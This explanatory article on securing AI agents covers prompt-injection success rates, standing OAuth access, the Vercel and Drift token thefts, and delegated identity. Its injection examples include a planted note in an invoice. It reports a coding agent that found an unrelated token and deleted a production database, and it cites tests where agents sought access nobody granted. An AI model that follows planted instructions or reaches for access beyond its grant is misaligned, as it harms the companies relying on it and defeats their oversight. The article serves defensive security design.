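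The comparison is partly a defence of using agents, since companies already accept the risk that employees will sometimes fall for phishing emails. In the university's article, Kohlbrenner doubts that the two risks are equal, because agents still fall for attacks that wouldn't fool a person. A clerk who found a note in an invoice asking for the customer list would probably ignore it or report it.

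Success rates also depend on the software around the model. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real web pages and tested them on two planners, the part of an agent that decides its next steps. With a conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks got through. Iqbal's own planner shows the model one element of the page at a time, so that text in one element can't influence a decision about another. It let 12.8% through, and none of those could get further than a request for the user's consent. It also disrupted 3.7% of tasks. Both planners are research systems, so 73.1% isn't an estimate for Comet or Claude in Chrome.

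Suppose a vendor gets the rate down to 1% per attempt. Critics reply that an attacker can keep trying. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so if the attempts are independent, 100 in a row all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The attacker reaches a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts. If the vendor cuts the rate by another factor of ten, to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. That helps a lot against someone who has to write each email to the clerk by hand, but much less against someone who can post a comment on a page that thousands of agents will read.

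Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, but often they aren't. If the clerk's agent reads the same customer's note every morning, a model that ignored it on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday. In the extreme case, one attack text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% that independent attempts would give.

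The formula also leaves out two ways that earlier attempts can affect later ones. An attacker who sees how an attempt failed can rewrite the text and try again, so later attempts may have a much better chance than the first. But the vendor may notice the failures and block their source, which lowers that chance.

If each attempt to misdirect an agent has a 1% chance of success, 10,000 attempts spread over many companies will produce 100 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Correlation between attempts affects only whether those successes are scattered or concentrated in the companies with the weakest set-up. A vendor with millions of users has reason to care about the average, but a single company needs to know how much damage one success could do.

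A published attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it and some indication of whether the attacker could adapt. Some tests count a scenario as lost if any one of 100 tries succeeds. A 1% result from such a test already includes the repetition, so applying the calculation above to it would greatly exaggerate the danger. If a test instead uses a fixed list of old attack texts and tries each one once, a 1% result could greatly understate the danger, because a real attacker would write new ones.

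### Limits outside the model

A company can't use any of these rates to work out how many emails its agent can safely read. Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, told Forkast that AI browsers are "trading away decades of hard-won security engineering for convenience". Bargury sells security products, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who don't, hold much the same view. They expect models to keep improving but argue that a model can't give the guarantees that the design of the surrounding system can. Iqbal wants the checks to run in code that page content can't override.

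For the clerk's errand, such a check might let the agent read invoices and send one message to the controller, and refuse everything else. The customer's note could still do some damage, such as getting the agent to leave an invoice off the list or copy a wrong amount. But it couldn't get the agent to send the customer list to a stranger or change a supplier's bank details, even if it fooled the model completely. The attack would succeed as often as before, but the attacker would gain much less from it.

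Where the check runs also matters. BragJack's extension wrote its commands into the vendor's trusted page, so a limit that exists only in that page may fail if the page is compromised. The finance system can refuse a forbidden operation whether someone has persuaded the agent or hijacked it, but only if the agent's requests arrive under a narrower permission than the clerk's. They don't when the agent works inside the clerk's session. Even with a narrower permission for the agent, a malicious extension could bypass the agent and use the clerk's own session if that session is open in the same browser.

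Fully restoring the same-origin policy would stop the theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated, but it would also stop the errand, which requires the same kind of transfer between sites. To block the theft and still allow the errand, the software that enforces the limit needs access to the clerk's request.

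## What standing access costs

While an agent works, the main danger is that somebody misleads it. Once it has finished an invoice task, the agent no longer needs its permission, but the permission remains valid. Anyone who obtains the token can still use it, and the agent can also use it on a later job unrelated to invoices.

### How a permission outlives its purpose

People grant access because someone needs it to do their work. They can easily put off removing it because leaving old access in place doesn't stop anyone's work.

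Suppose the clerk connects a vendor's agent to the finance system through the OAuth consent page, tries it for a week and goes back to making the list by hand. The refresh token is still on the vendor's server. In *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, Watson (2026) points out that OAuth 2.0 describes refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting" and has no binding rule on when they expire. Many services have since shortened their tokens' lifetimes, partly because they consider data such as mail and health records too sensitive for indefinite access.

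Six months without use is one of the events that can end a Google token, according to Google documentation quoted by a user in *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, a Google Groups discussion. That limit would end the clerk's token if the vendor had also forgotten it, but not if the vendor's software still uses it to check for new invoices every night.

A password change is also on the list, but only if the token covers Gmail. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* limits revocation to certain products, mainly mail, and exempts scripts built on Google's Apps Script platform. Under that rule, a grant that covers both mail and documents ends when the employee changes the password, but one that covers only documents may survive.

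A role created for a pilot project can keep its permissions after the pilot ends. For example, the IT department might give a trial agent a role that can read invoices. In the second week the agent fails because it can't open supplier records, so an administrator adds access to those, and later adds permission to edit because that is quicker than working out which operation the agent was missing. When the trial ends, nobody reduces the role's permissions. Cequence, which sells security for AI agents, reports that companies in its survey paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. It says many of those agents had real access to company systems, with credentials that nobody cleaned up, but doesn't say how many.

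When the clerk leaves the company, the personnel department asks IT to close the clerk's account. Whether that also ends the grants the clerk approved depends on the system. Closing the account usually won't affect a separate service account or API key the clerk set up for an agent. Veza, which sells software for managing access, says non-human identities typically last until someone deliberately removes them. In its customers' records, Veza found 824,000 accounts, 8% of the total, that still had working permissions but no owner in the personnel system.

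### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool one of its employees used.

The tool was the Context AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched in June 2025. Its AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's OAuth settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's mail and documents.

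In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the suite and the servers that ran it. On April 19, with information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens copied from it. Someone has to revoke them at the service that issued them, and in March Context.ai didn't know it needed to.

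The attacker appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment and then through further systems, listing and decrypting customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive to prevent anyone from reading it back, and the attacker read variables that lacked this mark.

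Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. It warned that deleting a Vercel account would not be enough, because a stolen database password would still work. Vercel then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional compromised accounts, plus some whose compromise seemed unrelated to the incident. It also warned that the breach of Context.ai's Google application might affect hundreds of users at many organizations. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, almost six months after its first bulletin.

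Early reports disagreed about the dates of the attack. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated the start to June 2024, then corrected it to February 2026, which reduced the estimated time the attacker had access from 22 months to about two.

The suite ran on Context.ai's servers and used tokens, one of which the attacker stole and used directly. The breach didn't involve a prompt injection, an agent exceeding its instructions, or an AI browser. AI matters here mainly because an agent that works across someone's applications gives that person a reason to approve broad access, which a simple spelling checker wouldn't.

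The employee may have approved the grant as much as nine months before the theft. If the grant had covered one presentation and expired that afternoon, the attacker would have had to be in Context.ai's systems the same afternoon, and would have got only that presentation. It's harder to judge what a narrower but permanent grant would have prevented, because neither company has explained how the attacker got from the employee's Workspace account to their Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the route was single sign-on, passwords found in mail or documents, or another connected application. If the attacker found a password in the mail, a grant that excluded mail might have stopped the attack there.

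### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens against many companies at once. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer, sales and support records, and Drift held a token for each of them.

Google's security researchers found that from August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to query the Salesforce records of one company after another (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). The attacker counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then requested their contents, with up to 10,000 cases in one query. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage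 service. Any working key in an old support case would have given the attacker standing access to another system.

The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to check them for unusual activity by the Drift connection user, the name Drift used to sign in to Salesforce. An agent in the clerk's browser has no separate name to search for.

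In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen said Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations. That isn't a count of confirmed thefts, and Salesforce spoke of only a "small number of customers". Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organization linked to Drift, so the attacker didn't have to break into each company separately. A company that had carefully limited its own employees' access could still lose its records because a vendor stored its token with those of other customers.

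On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Google said the attacks stopped. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The scope of the grants limited the loss, because the attacker could reach only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

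Shorter-lived permissions would probably have helped less with Drift than with Context.ai's suite. People make presentations only now and then, so a suite that helps with them needs access only occasionally. A sales chat agent may need Salesforce at any hour, so it would constantly request new access, and an attacker inside the vendor's systems might be able to request it too. Limiting scope suits this work better, because an agent talking to one visitor may need that visitor's record but has little reason to export 10,000 support cases.

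### Damage without an attacker

Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents, and agents with broad credentials have caused some.

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses and keeps its data with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026 it gave a routine task to a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor. According to the founder's account, quoted by the software-failure site The Daily WTF, the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's programming interface. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database, which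 PocketOS's customers relied on.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company recovered the database with all the customer's data, and that the backups had only seemed to be gone. Railway has its reputation to protect, but it also held the backups, and the OECD's summary is AI-generated.

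The founder complains that nothing warned PocketOS how much the token could do, and Abdelwahab largely concedes this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and the easiest way to create one produced the broadest kind. The founder wanted a token that could only change domains, but Railway's three kinds differ only in where they apply. Even a project token might not have protected the database, since a token for the production project could presumably still delete that project's storage.

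Railway now gives users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its programming interface. Its website already had this delay, but the interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. The delay protects a company against deletion even when a token grants too much access, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying a database.

In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. The cause is disputed. TechTarget relays a Financial Times report in which an unnamed source blamed Amazon's coding agent Kiro, saying it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader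 permissions than expected". The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon calls that claim entirely false.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because a role can be too broad and an agent can also make a bad choice with it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same things, but Abdelwahab argues that agents are more likely to. A person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from its interpretation of a task and may not grasp that one of two similar volumes keeps a business running. Neither case shows how often agents with too much access make such mistakes, because companies have little reason to publicise an agent that had far too much access and did nothing wrong with it.

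The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in tests also sought access that nobody had given them.

### An exposure calculation

One rough measure of surplus access is the number of documents a permission reaches multiplied by the number of hours it lasts. To take invented figures, suppose an agent has a grant that reaches 40,000 documents for 180 days, or 4,320 hours. The agent uses it for 4 hours, on 30 documents. The grant's exposure is

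40,000 × 4,320 = 172,800,000 document-hours,

while the task needed

30 × 4 = 120 document-hours.

| Permission | Documents | Hours | Document-hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As granted | 40,000 | 4,320 | 172,800,000 | None |
| Only the task's documents | 30 | 4,320 | 129,600 | 1,333 times |
| Only the task's hours | 40,000 | 4 | 160,000 | 1,080 times |
| Both | 30 | 4 | 120 | 1,440,000 times |

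The two reductions multiply because each remaining document is exposed for fewer hours. With these figures, narrowing the scope alone reduces exposure about as much as shortening the time alone. For a task that used 3,000 documents for ten minutes, the time limit would reduce exposure far more.

The number of hours a permission lasts matters, even though a thief can copy thousands of documents in minutes, because it affects whether the permission still works when the thief arrives. Suppose a thief steals the token at a random moment in the 180 days and copies everything it opens at that moment. The average number of documents lost is then the document-hours divided by 4,320, the number of hours in the 180 days. That is 40,000 for the original grant, 37 if only the time is limited, 30 if only the scope is limited, and 0.03 if both are.

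The averages of 37 and 30 documents are close, but the risks are very different. If the company limits only the scope, it is certain to lose 30 documents in such a theft. If it limits only the time, it has a 1 in 1,080 chance of losing all 40,000 and otherwise loses nothing. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss may reasonably prefer to limit the scope, even if the average loss were somewhat higher.

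Real thieves also tend to stay for a while, as in the Drift case, where the attacker was active for at least ten days. If a thief watches a vendor's systems for ten days out of the 180, the chance that a single four-hour permission overlaps with the visit is about 1 in 18, rather than 1 in 1,080. If the agent gets a new permission every morning, the thief is sure to be there for several of them. The time limit then does little to prevent the theft, and the company relies on the permission's scope for protection.

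Document-hours measure what a thief could reach with the permission, not the harm an agent can do during the task. If a note in an invoice misleads the clerk's agent, the agent can leak or alter the 30 documents it is working on, however soon its permission expires. The PocketOS deletion destroyed one storage volume in nine seconds, which comes to only 0.0025 volume-hours.

The measure also gives every document the same weight. The Drift attacker searched huge exports for the few records that contained a password. A company with one such record among its 40,000 documents would gain more by removing the password than by removing 10,000 ordinary documents from the grant.

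### How common standing access is

Companies that sell tools for limiting access have paid for most of the research on how common standing access is. CyberArk, for example, sells controls on privileged access, meaning access to sensitive systems or administrative functions. In November 2025, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 500 US workers in security, database and software jobs for CyberArk's *New Study*. Of those surveyed, 91% said at least half of their organization's privileged access was always on. Only 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access, in which a permission starts when someone needs it and ends soon after.

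The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted Cequence's survey on agents, which covered 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. While 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, only 33% limited agents' access to their task. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* breaks down the other two-thirds. About 46% described broad standing access, which most of them reviewed periodically. Nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, much as an AI browser gets its user's permissions, and almost 9% had no consistent process. Cequence's announcement groups all of these under "broad standing permissions".

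The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran two surveys of IT and security professionals in January 2026. A company that sells security for agents paid for each survey and helped write the questions. Aembit sponsored the survey reported in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which had 228 responses. In it, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary, and 33% didn't know how often their organization replaced its agents' credentials. Token Security sponsored the other survey, which had 418 responses and found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

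Survey results on agent incidents can vary a good deal. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The figure was 47% in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance also published, five days earlier, with Zenity as sponsor. A respondent who counts an agent's harmless mistake as an incident will answer differently from one who counts only a breach.

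Records of what people do with their access avoid that problem. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analysed 90 days of activity by 2.4 million users with 3.6 billion permissions between them. They used 4% of their permissions and opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of users could change or delete sensitive data. Oso sells permission controls for agents, but its counting method does not particularly exaggerate unused access. It treats each kind of action on each kind of record as one permission, so a person who can read 500 sales records and opens one of them has used that permission in full.

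The other 96% isn't all surplus, because people need some permissions less than once every 90 days. A clerk who closes the books once a year wouldn't use the permission to do so in most 90-day periods. Veza's customer data, published in December 2025, is also consistent with a large surplus. Veza classes 38% of all accounts as dormant, though some of these may be spares kept for emergencies.

It is less certain that the surplus leads to more incidents. Teleport (2026), which sells identity controls for company infrastructure, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders and found 4.5 times as many incidents at companies that gave AI systems excessive permissions. Teleport says in its press release that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher rate, while InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) uses the more careful word "linked". Companies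 with many agents may have both more permissions and more incidents, and companies often learn from an incident that their permissions were excessive. The breaches and the PocketOS deletion are better evidence that broad access causes harm, because one can trace the token from the grant to the damage.

Standing access also has the practical advantage of being there when someone needs it. In CyberArk's survey, 66% of respondents said that traditional reviews of privileged access delay projects, and 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to work faster.

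## Giving the agent an identity of its own

If an agent and an employee share an account, a company can't reduce the agent's access without reducing the employee's. With an identity of its own, the agent can have fewer permissions than the employee, and the finance system's log can show which of them cancelled an invoice. But a separate identity doesn't guarantee narrow permissions. Drift had its own user name in Salesforce, and the thief who used it could still request 10,000 support cases in one query.

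### Three ways to run the invoice errand

Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only the clerk, as when a browser agent uses the clerk's session cookie. Under delegation, the credential identifies both the agent and the clerk whose authority it is using. The agent can also act only as itself, through a service account with no connection to the clerk.

Suppose the agent misreads the page and cancels an overdue invoice instead of copying it.

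| | Impersonation | Delegation | Agent acts only as itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the finance system can check | The clerk's rights and any limits in the credential | The clerk's rights, the agent's rights and any limits in the credential | The agent's rights and any limits in the credential |
| What the log shows | The clerk cancelled the invoice | The invoice agent cancelled it, acting for the clerk | The invoice agent cancelled it |
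| Who answers for the mistake | The clerk | The clerk for the request, the agent's owner for how the agent carried it out | The agent's owner |

The last row describes a sensible default, but each company has to decide this for itself, because a log can only show who acted.

Impersonation doesn't have to mean broad access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard that defines impersonation and delegation for OAuth, notes that an impersonation credential can have a limited scope or lifetime, or work only once. A read-only token would have prevented the cancellation even if it identified only the clerk. But the finance system couldn't have a rule that lets the clerk, but not the agent, cancel invoices, because it couldn't tell them apart.

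An agent that acts only as itself has the opposite problem. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) says that when a service account does something wrong, the log contains "almost no information at all" about which user's request led to it. The finance system can't check that user's rights either. A clerk who may see only the northern region's invoices could ask the agent for the southern region's, and the agent would fetch them with its own access, which is the same failure as in the Tymshare compiler. A service account is better suited to jobs that no particular employee requested, such as a nightly count of overdue invoices.

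*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, that agents should never impersonate users and should work only under a user's delegation. Even the nightly count would then need a user to delegate it.

Microsoft said in July 2026 guidance that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent uses its own identity, a user's or a mixture. They discover this during an incident, when the logs show which tool the agent used but not who authorized it.

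### How token exchange works

OAuth token exchange is a standard way to obtain a delegated credential. An application gives the authorization server a token it already has and receives a different one. For the clerk's errand, it could work like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent's application, which receives a token that identifies the clerk.
2. The application sends this to the authorization server as the "subject token", together with an "actor token" that identifies the agent. It also names the system and the scope it wants.
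3. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a "may_act" entry that names who is allowed to.
4. The server issues a new token for the finance system. In one example that Jones and colleagues give, the new token lasts one minute.

Decoded, the new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
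  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "exp": 1796375100,
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" field is the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the system that should accept it. The "exp" field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 9:05 a.m. UTC on December 4, 2026. The "sub" (subject) field is the clerk, and "act" (actor) is the agent. The authorization server normally signs the token, so the agent can't replace the clerk's name with the controller's.

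If the application leaves out the actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token. Even if the application sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to put both names in the result. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout its systems and still be unable to distinguish agents from employees in its logs.

The request in step 2 can also produce more access than intended. A single token can cover several systems, but every scope in it applies to all of them. If the agent requests "read" and "send" for both the finance system and the mail system, it gets four permissions, although the task needs only "read" in the finance system and "send" in the mail system. Using a separate exchange for each system avoids this.

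The original and new tokens also have no lasting link. If the clerk's original token is revoked, the new one may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

### Proving which program is acting

The actor token is only as trustworthy as the agent's proof of its identity. An API key proves only that the caller has the key. *Back to the Future*, NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, points out that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

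Workload identity replaces the stored key with a credential that depends on where and how a program runs. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this that gives each program an address-like name, such as spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent. When the program starts, it requests a credential from an identity service, typically through a component on the same machine. The component checks facts that the operating system or cloud provider can confirm, such as which machine the program is on and which system account it runs under, so the program doesn't need a password. If these facts match the company's record for the invoice agent, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token with that name, and gets a new one before it expires.

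The agent's configuration file contains no key for a thief to copy, but an attacker who controls the machine while the agent is running may be able to obtain the credential the same way the agent does. Tokens the agent gets with its credential can also leak. NIST recommends tying them to a cryptographic key the agent holds, so that a token copied from a log is useless by itself.

Workload identity shows which program is running, but not what it has read. The invoice agent's certificate stays valid after a customer's note has misled the model. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a record of who gave authority to whom from a record of where each piece of content came from. In their view, a system needs both records to decide whether to allow an action. Identity standards mainly supply the record of authority.

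### The intersection rule

A delegated credential makes it possible to combine three sets of permissions. Let U be what the user may do, A what the agent may do for anyone, and T what the user or the company granted for this task. The agent may do only what is in all three:

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ T

Each set of permissions can block something the other two allow. The clerk may submit payments, but the company can prohibit the agent from doing so, even when the clerk asks. The agent may read invoices from every region because it works for clerks everywhere, but it can't read southern invoices when it works for a northern clerk. Both the clerk and the agent may read customers' contracts, but the agent can't read them during a task that doesn't involve them.

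Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about the operator, their term for the company that deploys an agent. A user may request something the operator prohibits, and the operator may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. Ibrahim and Li propose checking every action against the agent's identity and the authority it has been given, in addition to the company's existing access rules. The company could then keep its rules for the clerk and add the agent's limits.

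The three sets can change while a token is valid. If the clerk moves to another department at noon, U shrinks, but a token issued at 11:55 still contains the same scope. Ibrahim and Li criticise OAuth because a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. The finance system has to either look up the clerk's current rights at each request or rely on the token expiring quickly. Microsoft recommends that every system repeat the check on each call instead of assuming an earlier system did it properly.

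The information is also split between systems, since the finance system usually stores the clerk's rights and the identity service may store the agent's. NIST points to AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that gives applications a common way to request access decisions from a separate policy service. Working out T from a clerk's one-sentence request is a separate, harder problem.

### When several people read the answer

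The intersection rule checks the permissions of the person who asked, but not those of anyone else who sees the answer. Suppose the agent works in a chat channel whose members are the controller, the clerk and a temporary worker. The controller asks for the overdue invoices with each customer's credit limit. The controller may see credit limits, the agent may read them and the task requires them, so every check passes. The agent then posts the list in the channel, where the temporary worker reads it despite having no permission to see credit limits.

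Okta's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* describes a sales representative who asks an agent in a shared channel for competitive pricing. The agent uses its own access and retrieves executives' discount levels and confidential notes on other people's deals. Okta recommends filtering records by the requester's rights before the agent receives them. That would keep the discounts from the representative, but it wouldn't keep the credit limits from the temporary worker, because the controller who asked for them had the right to do so.

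To protect against the other readers, U would have to be the intersection of everyone's rights:

U = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

Under the stricter rule, the agent could show the controller only what the temporary worker may see while the temporary worker is in the channel. A single guest could therefore make the agent nearly useless to everyone else. The rule also doesn't cover someone who joins later and reads old answers. Sending the answer to the controller privately avoids both problems, provided the agent doesn't later repeat it from memory in the channel.

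### When one agent passes work to another

The invoice agent might leave the email to a second agent that handles the company's mail. The mail agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the authorization server can record both agents by placing one "act" entry inside another:

```json
"act": { "sub": "mail-agent", "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" } }
```

The outer entry identifies the agent that is acting now. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to ignore the inner entries when it decides whether to allow a request, because they are only a history. If the company has prohibited the invoice agent from writing to outsiders, the mail system won't apply that limit just because the invoice agent appears in the chain, so the authorization server has to build the limit into the mail agent's token.

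Each agent should therefore be able to pass on only authority that it has, and preferably less. Otherwise an agent could escape its own limits by asking a more powerful agent for help. If T₁ is the invoice agent's grant and T₂ is the mail agent's, the rule is T₂ ⊆ T₁. Okta describes attacks in which a compromised research agent embeds hidden financial instructions. If the research agent has no authority to make payments, a finance agent that works only under the authority passed to it can't make them either. The rule doesn't help if the finance agent uses its own standing account to follow the instructions.

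Passing on every permission unchanged would satisfy the rule, but it would miss a chance to narrow access. In another of Okta's examples, a help-desk agent starts three helpers to query the staff directory, check cloud permissions and review recent tickets. Each helper inherits all the first agent's elevated privileges, although it needs to read only one system.

A helper may also need a permission the first agent lacks. For example, the mail agent has to look up the controller's address in the directory, which the invoice agent may not have access to. The mail agent then needs a separate grant from the clerk or the company, because the invoice agent can't pass on a permission it doesn't have.

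Narrowing permissions at every step doesn't limit what an agent can learn by combining the results. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge, so two agents with narrow permissions may both report to a third. Microsoft warns that an agent connected to email, files, tickets and a code repository can look low-risk in each system, yet be able to do something across them that nobody approved as a whole. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems.

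### A permanent name with temporary rights

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. The owner handles approvals and incidents. Agents shouldn't share a secret, because the company then can't tell which agent acted and can't cut one off without affecting the others. Roles should match small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and changing data.

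Under Microsoft's guidance, an agent keeps the same identity while its entitlements, such as roles, tokens and approvals, are time-limited. The invoice agent would keep its name for as long as the company uses it, but its permission to read three invoices might last ten minutes.

Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a blog post from October 2025, argues instead for giving an agent a new identity for every mission. Each identity expires automatically and can't pass its permissions to the next, so they can't build up as they do when a team keeps widening one agent's role.

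An agent that ran once every working day and got a new identity each time would go through about 250 identities in a year, and an investigator would have to establish that they all belonged to the same agent. Much of the benefit of a new identity is that its permissions expire, but a stable identity's permissions can expire too. Auth0 likewise separates the identity from the short-lived credential for each operation, although it accepts that an agent created for a single query might exist only for that task. In February 2026, NIST asked for public comment on whether identities should be fixed or specific to a task, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

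Giving each agent a human owner is less controversial. In May 2026, Enterprise Security Tech reported on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies. It quoted a commentator who wants someone to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can touch and what risks it may take. The agencies themselves recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity.

Microsoft also lists the fields that a log entry should contain. For the clerk's errand, they might look like this:

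| Field | Entry when the agent reads an invoice |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | invoice-agent |
| Role used | Overdue-invoice reader |
| Effective scope | Read three overdue invoices |
| Resource accessed | Invoice 1042 |
| Action taken | Read |
| "On behalf of" user | clerk@example.com |
| Timestamp | December 4, 2026, 09:02:14 UTC |
| Correlation ID | run-7731 |

The correlation ID links entries in different systems. The mail system would record the same ID when the agent sends the list, so an investigator could follow the task from one log to the other. Microsoft calls a log that contains only the model's replies useless for investigations. Auth0 also wants a record of each decision to allow or refuse an action, the plan the agent was following and the input that led to it.

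That input matters because a misled agent can produce normal entries in all eight fields. Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents that approve payments while appearing legitimate in the logs. A separate identity still makes unusual behaviour easier to notice. Okta gives the example of an agent that normally opens 15 customer records a day and then takes 500 in ten minutes. If the agent worked under the clerk's name, those requests would be mixed with the clerk's own.

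### Finding the agents already in use

A company can assign an owner only to an agent it knows about. Microsoft advises companies to inventory their agents within 30 to 90 days, before deploying more. An administrator has to combine several sources for the inventory, because agents connect in different ways.

Records of OAuth grants show which outside applications employees have connected to services such as Google Workspace or Salesforce. Vercel's administrators could probably have found Context.ai's office suite this way. Lists of service accounts and API keys cover programs that sign in by themselves, but often don't show whether a language model is choosing the program's actions, so someone has to find the person who created the account and ask. Software inventories of employees' computers can reveal browser extensions, desktop apps and coding agents. Network logs may show traffic to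 AI vendors, but may not distinguish an agent from an ordinary chatbot.

Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a product directory updated in November 2026, lists tools for employees' own agents. It describes one from BeyondTrust that finds agents on employees' machines and distinguishes the agents' actions from the user's. Since October, another tool, from Aembit, has given each personal agent an identity that is linked to the employee but that the company can revoke separately. Agent Security Index had not yet tested either product.

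These methods can still miss an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop or in a vendor's cloud browser. Employees also have a reason not to report an agent if doing so means losing it. NIST argues that consumers will keep sharing credentials with agents unless the "secure path" is the "easy path." A clerk who can connect an agent in two minutes but would have to wait two weeks for an approved one is likely to do the same.

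Okta, citing The Times, says only 54% of organizations can see exactly what their agents are doing. It calls the agents at the other 46% "rogue actors". That goes too far, because an unmonitored agent may be doing what its user asked.

### Standards work in late 2026

Companies can already use token exchange and SPIFFE. How to combine them for agents is still the subject of drafts and consultations.

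NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened its project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse listing for a NIST conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published two posts on the subject, the August one on common mistakes and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In September, it also finalized guidelines on protecting people's and agents' identity and access tokens from misuse.

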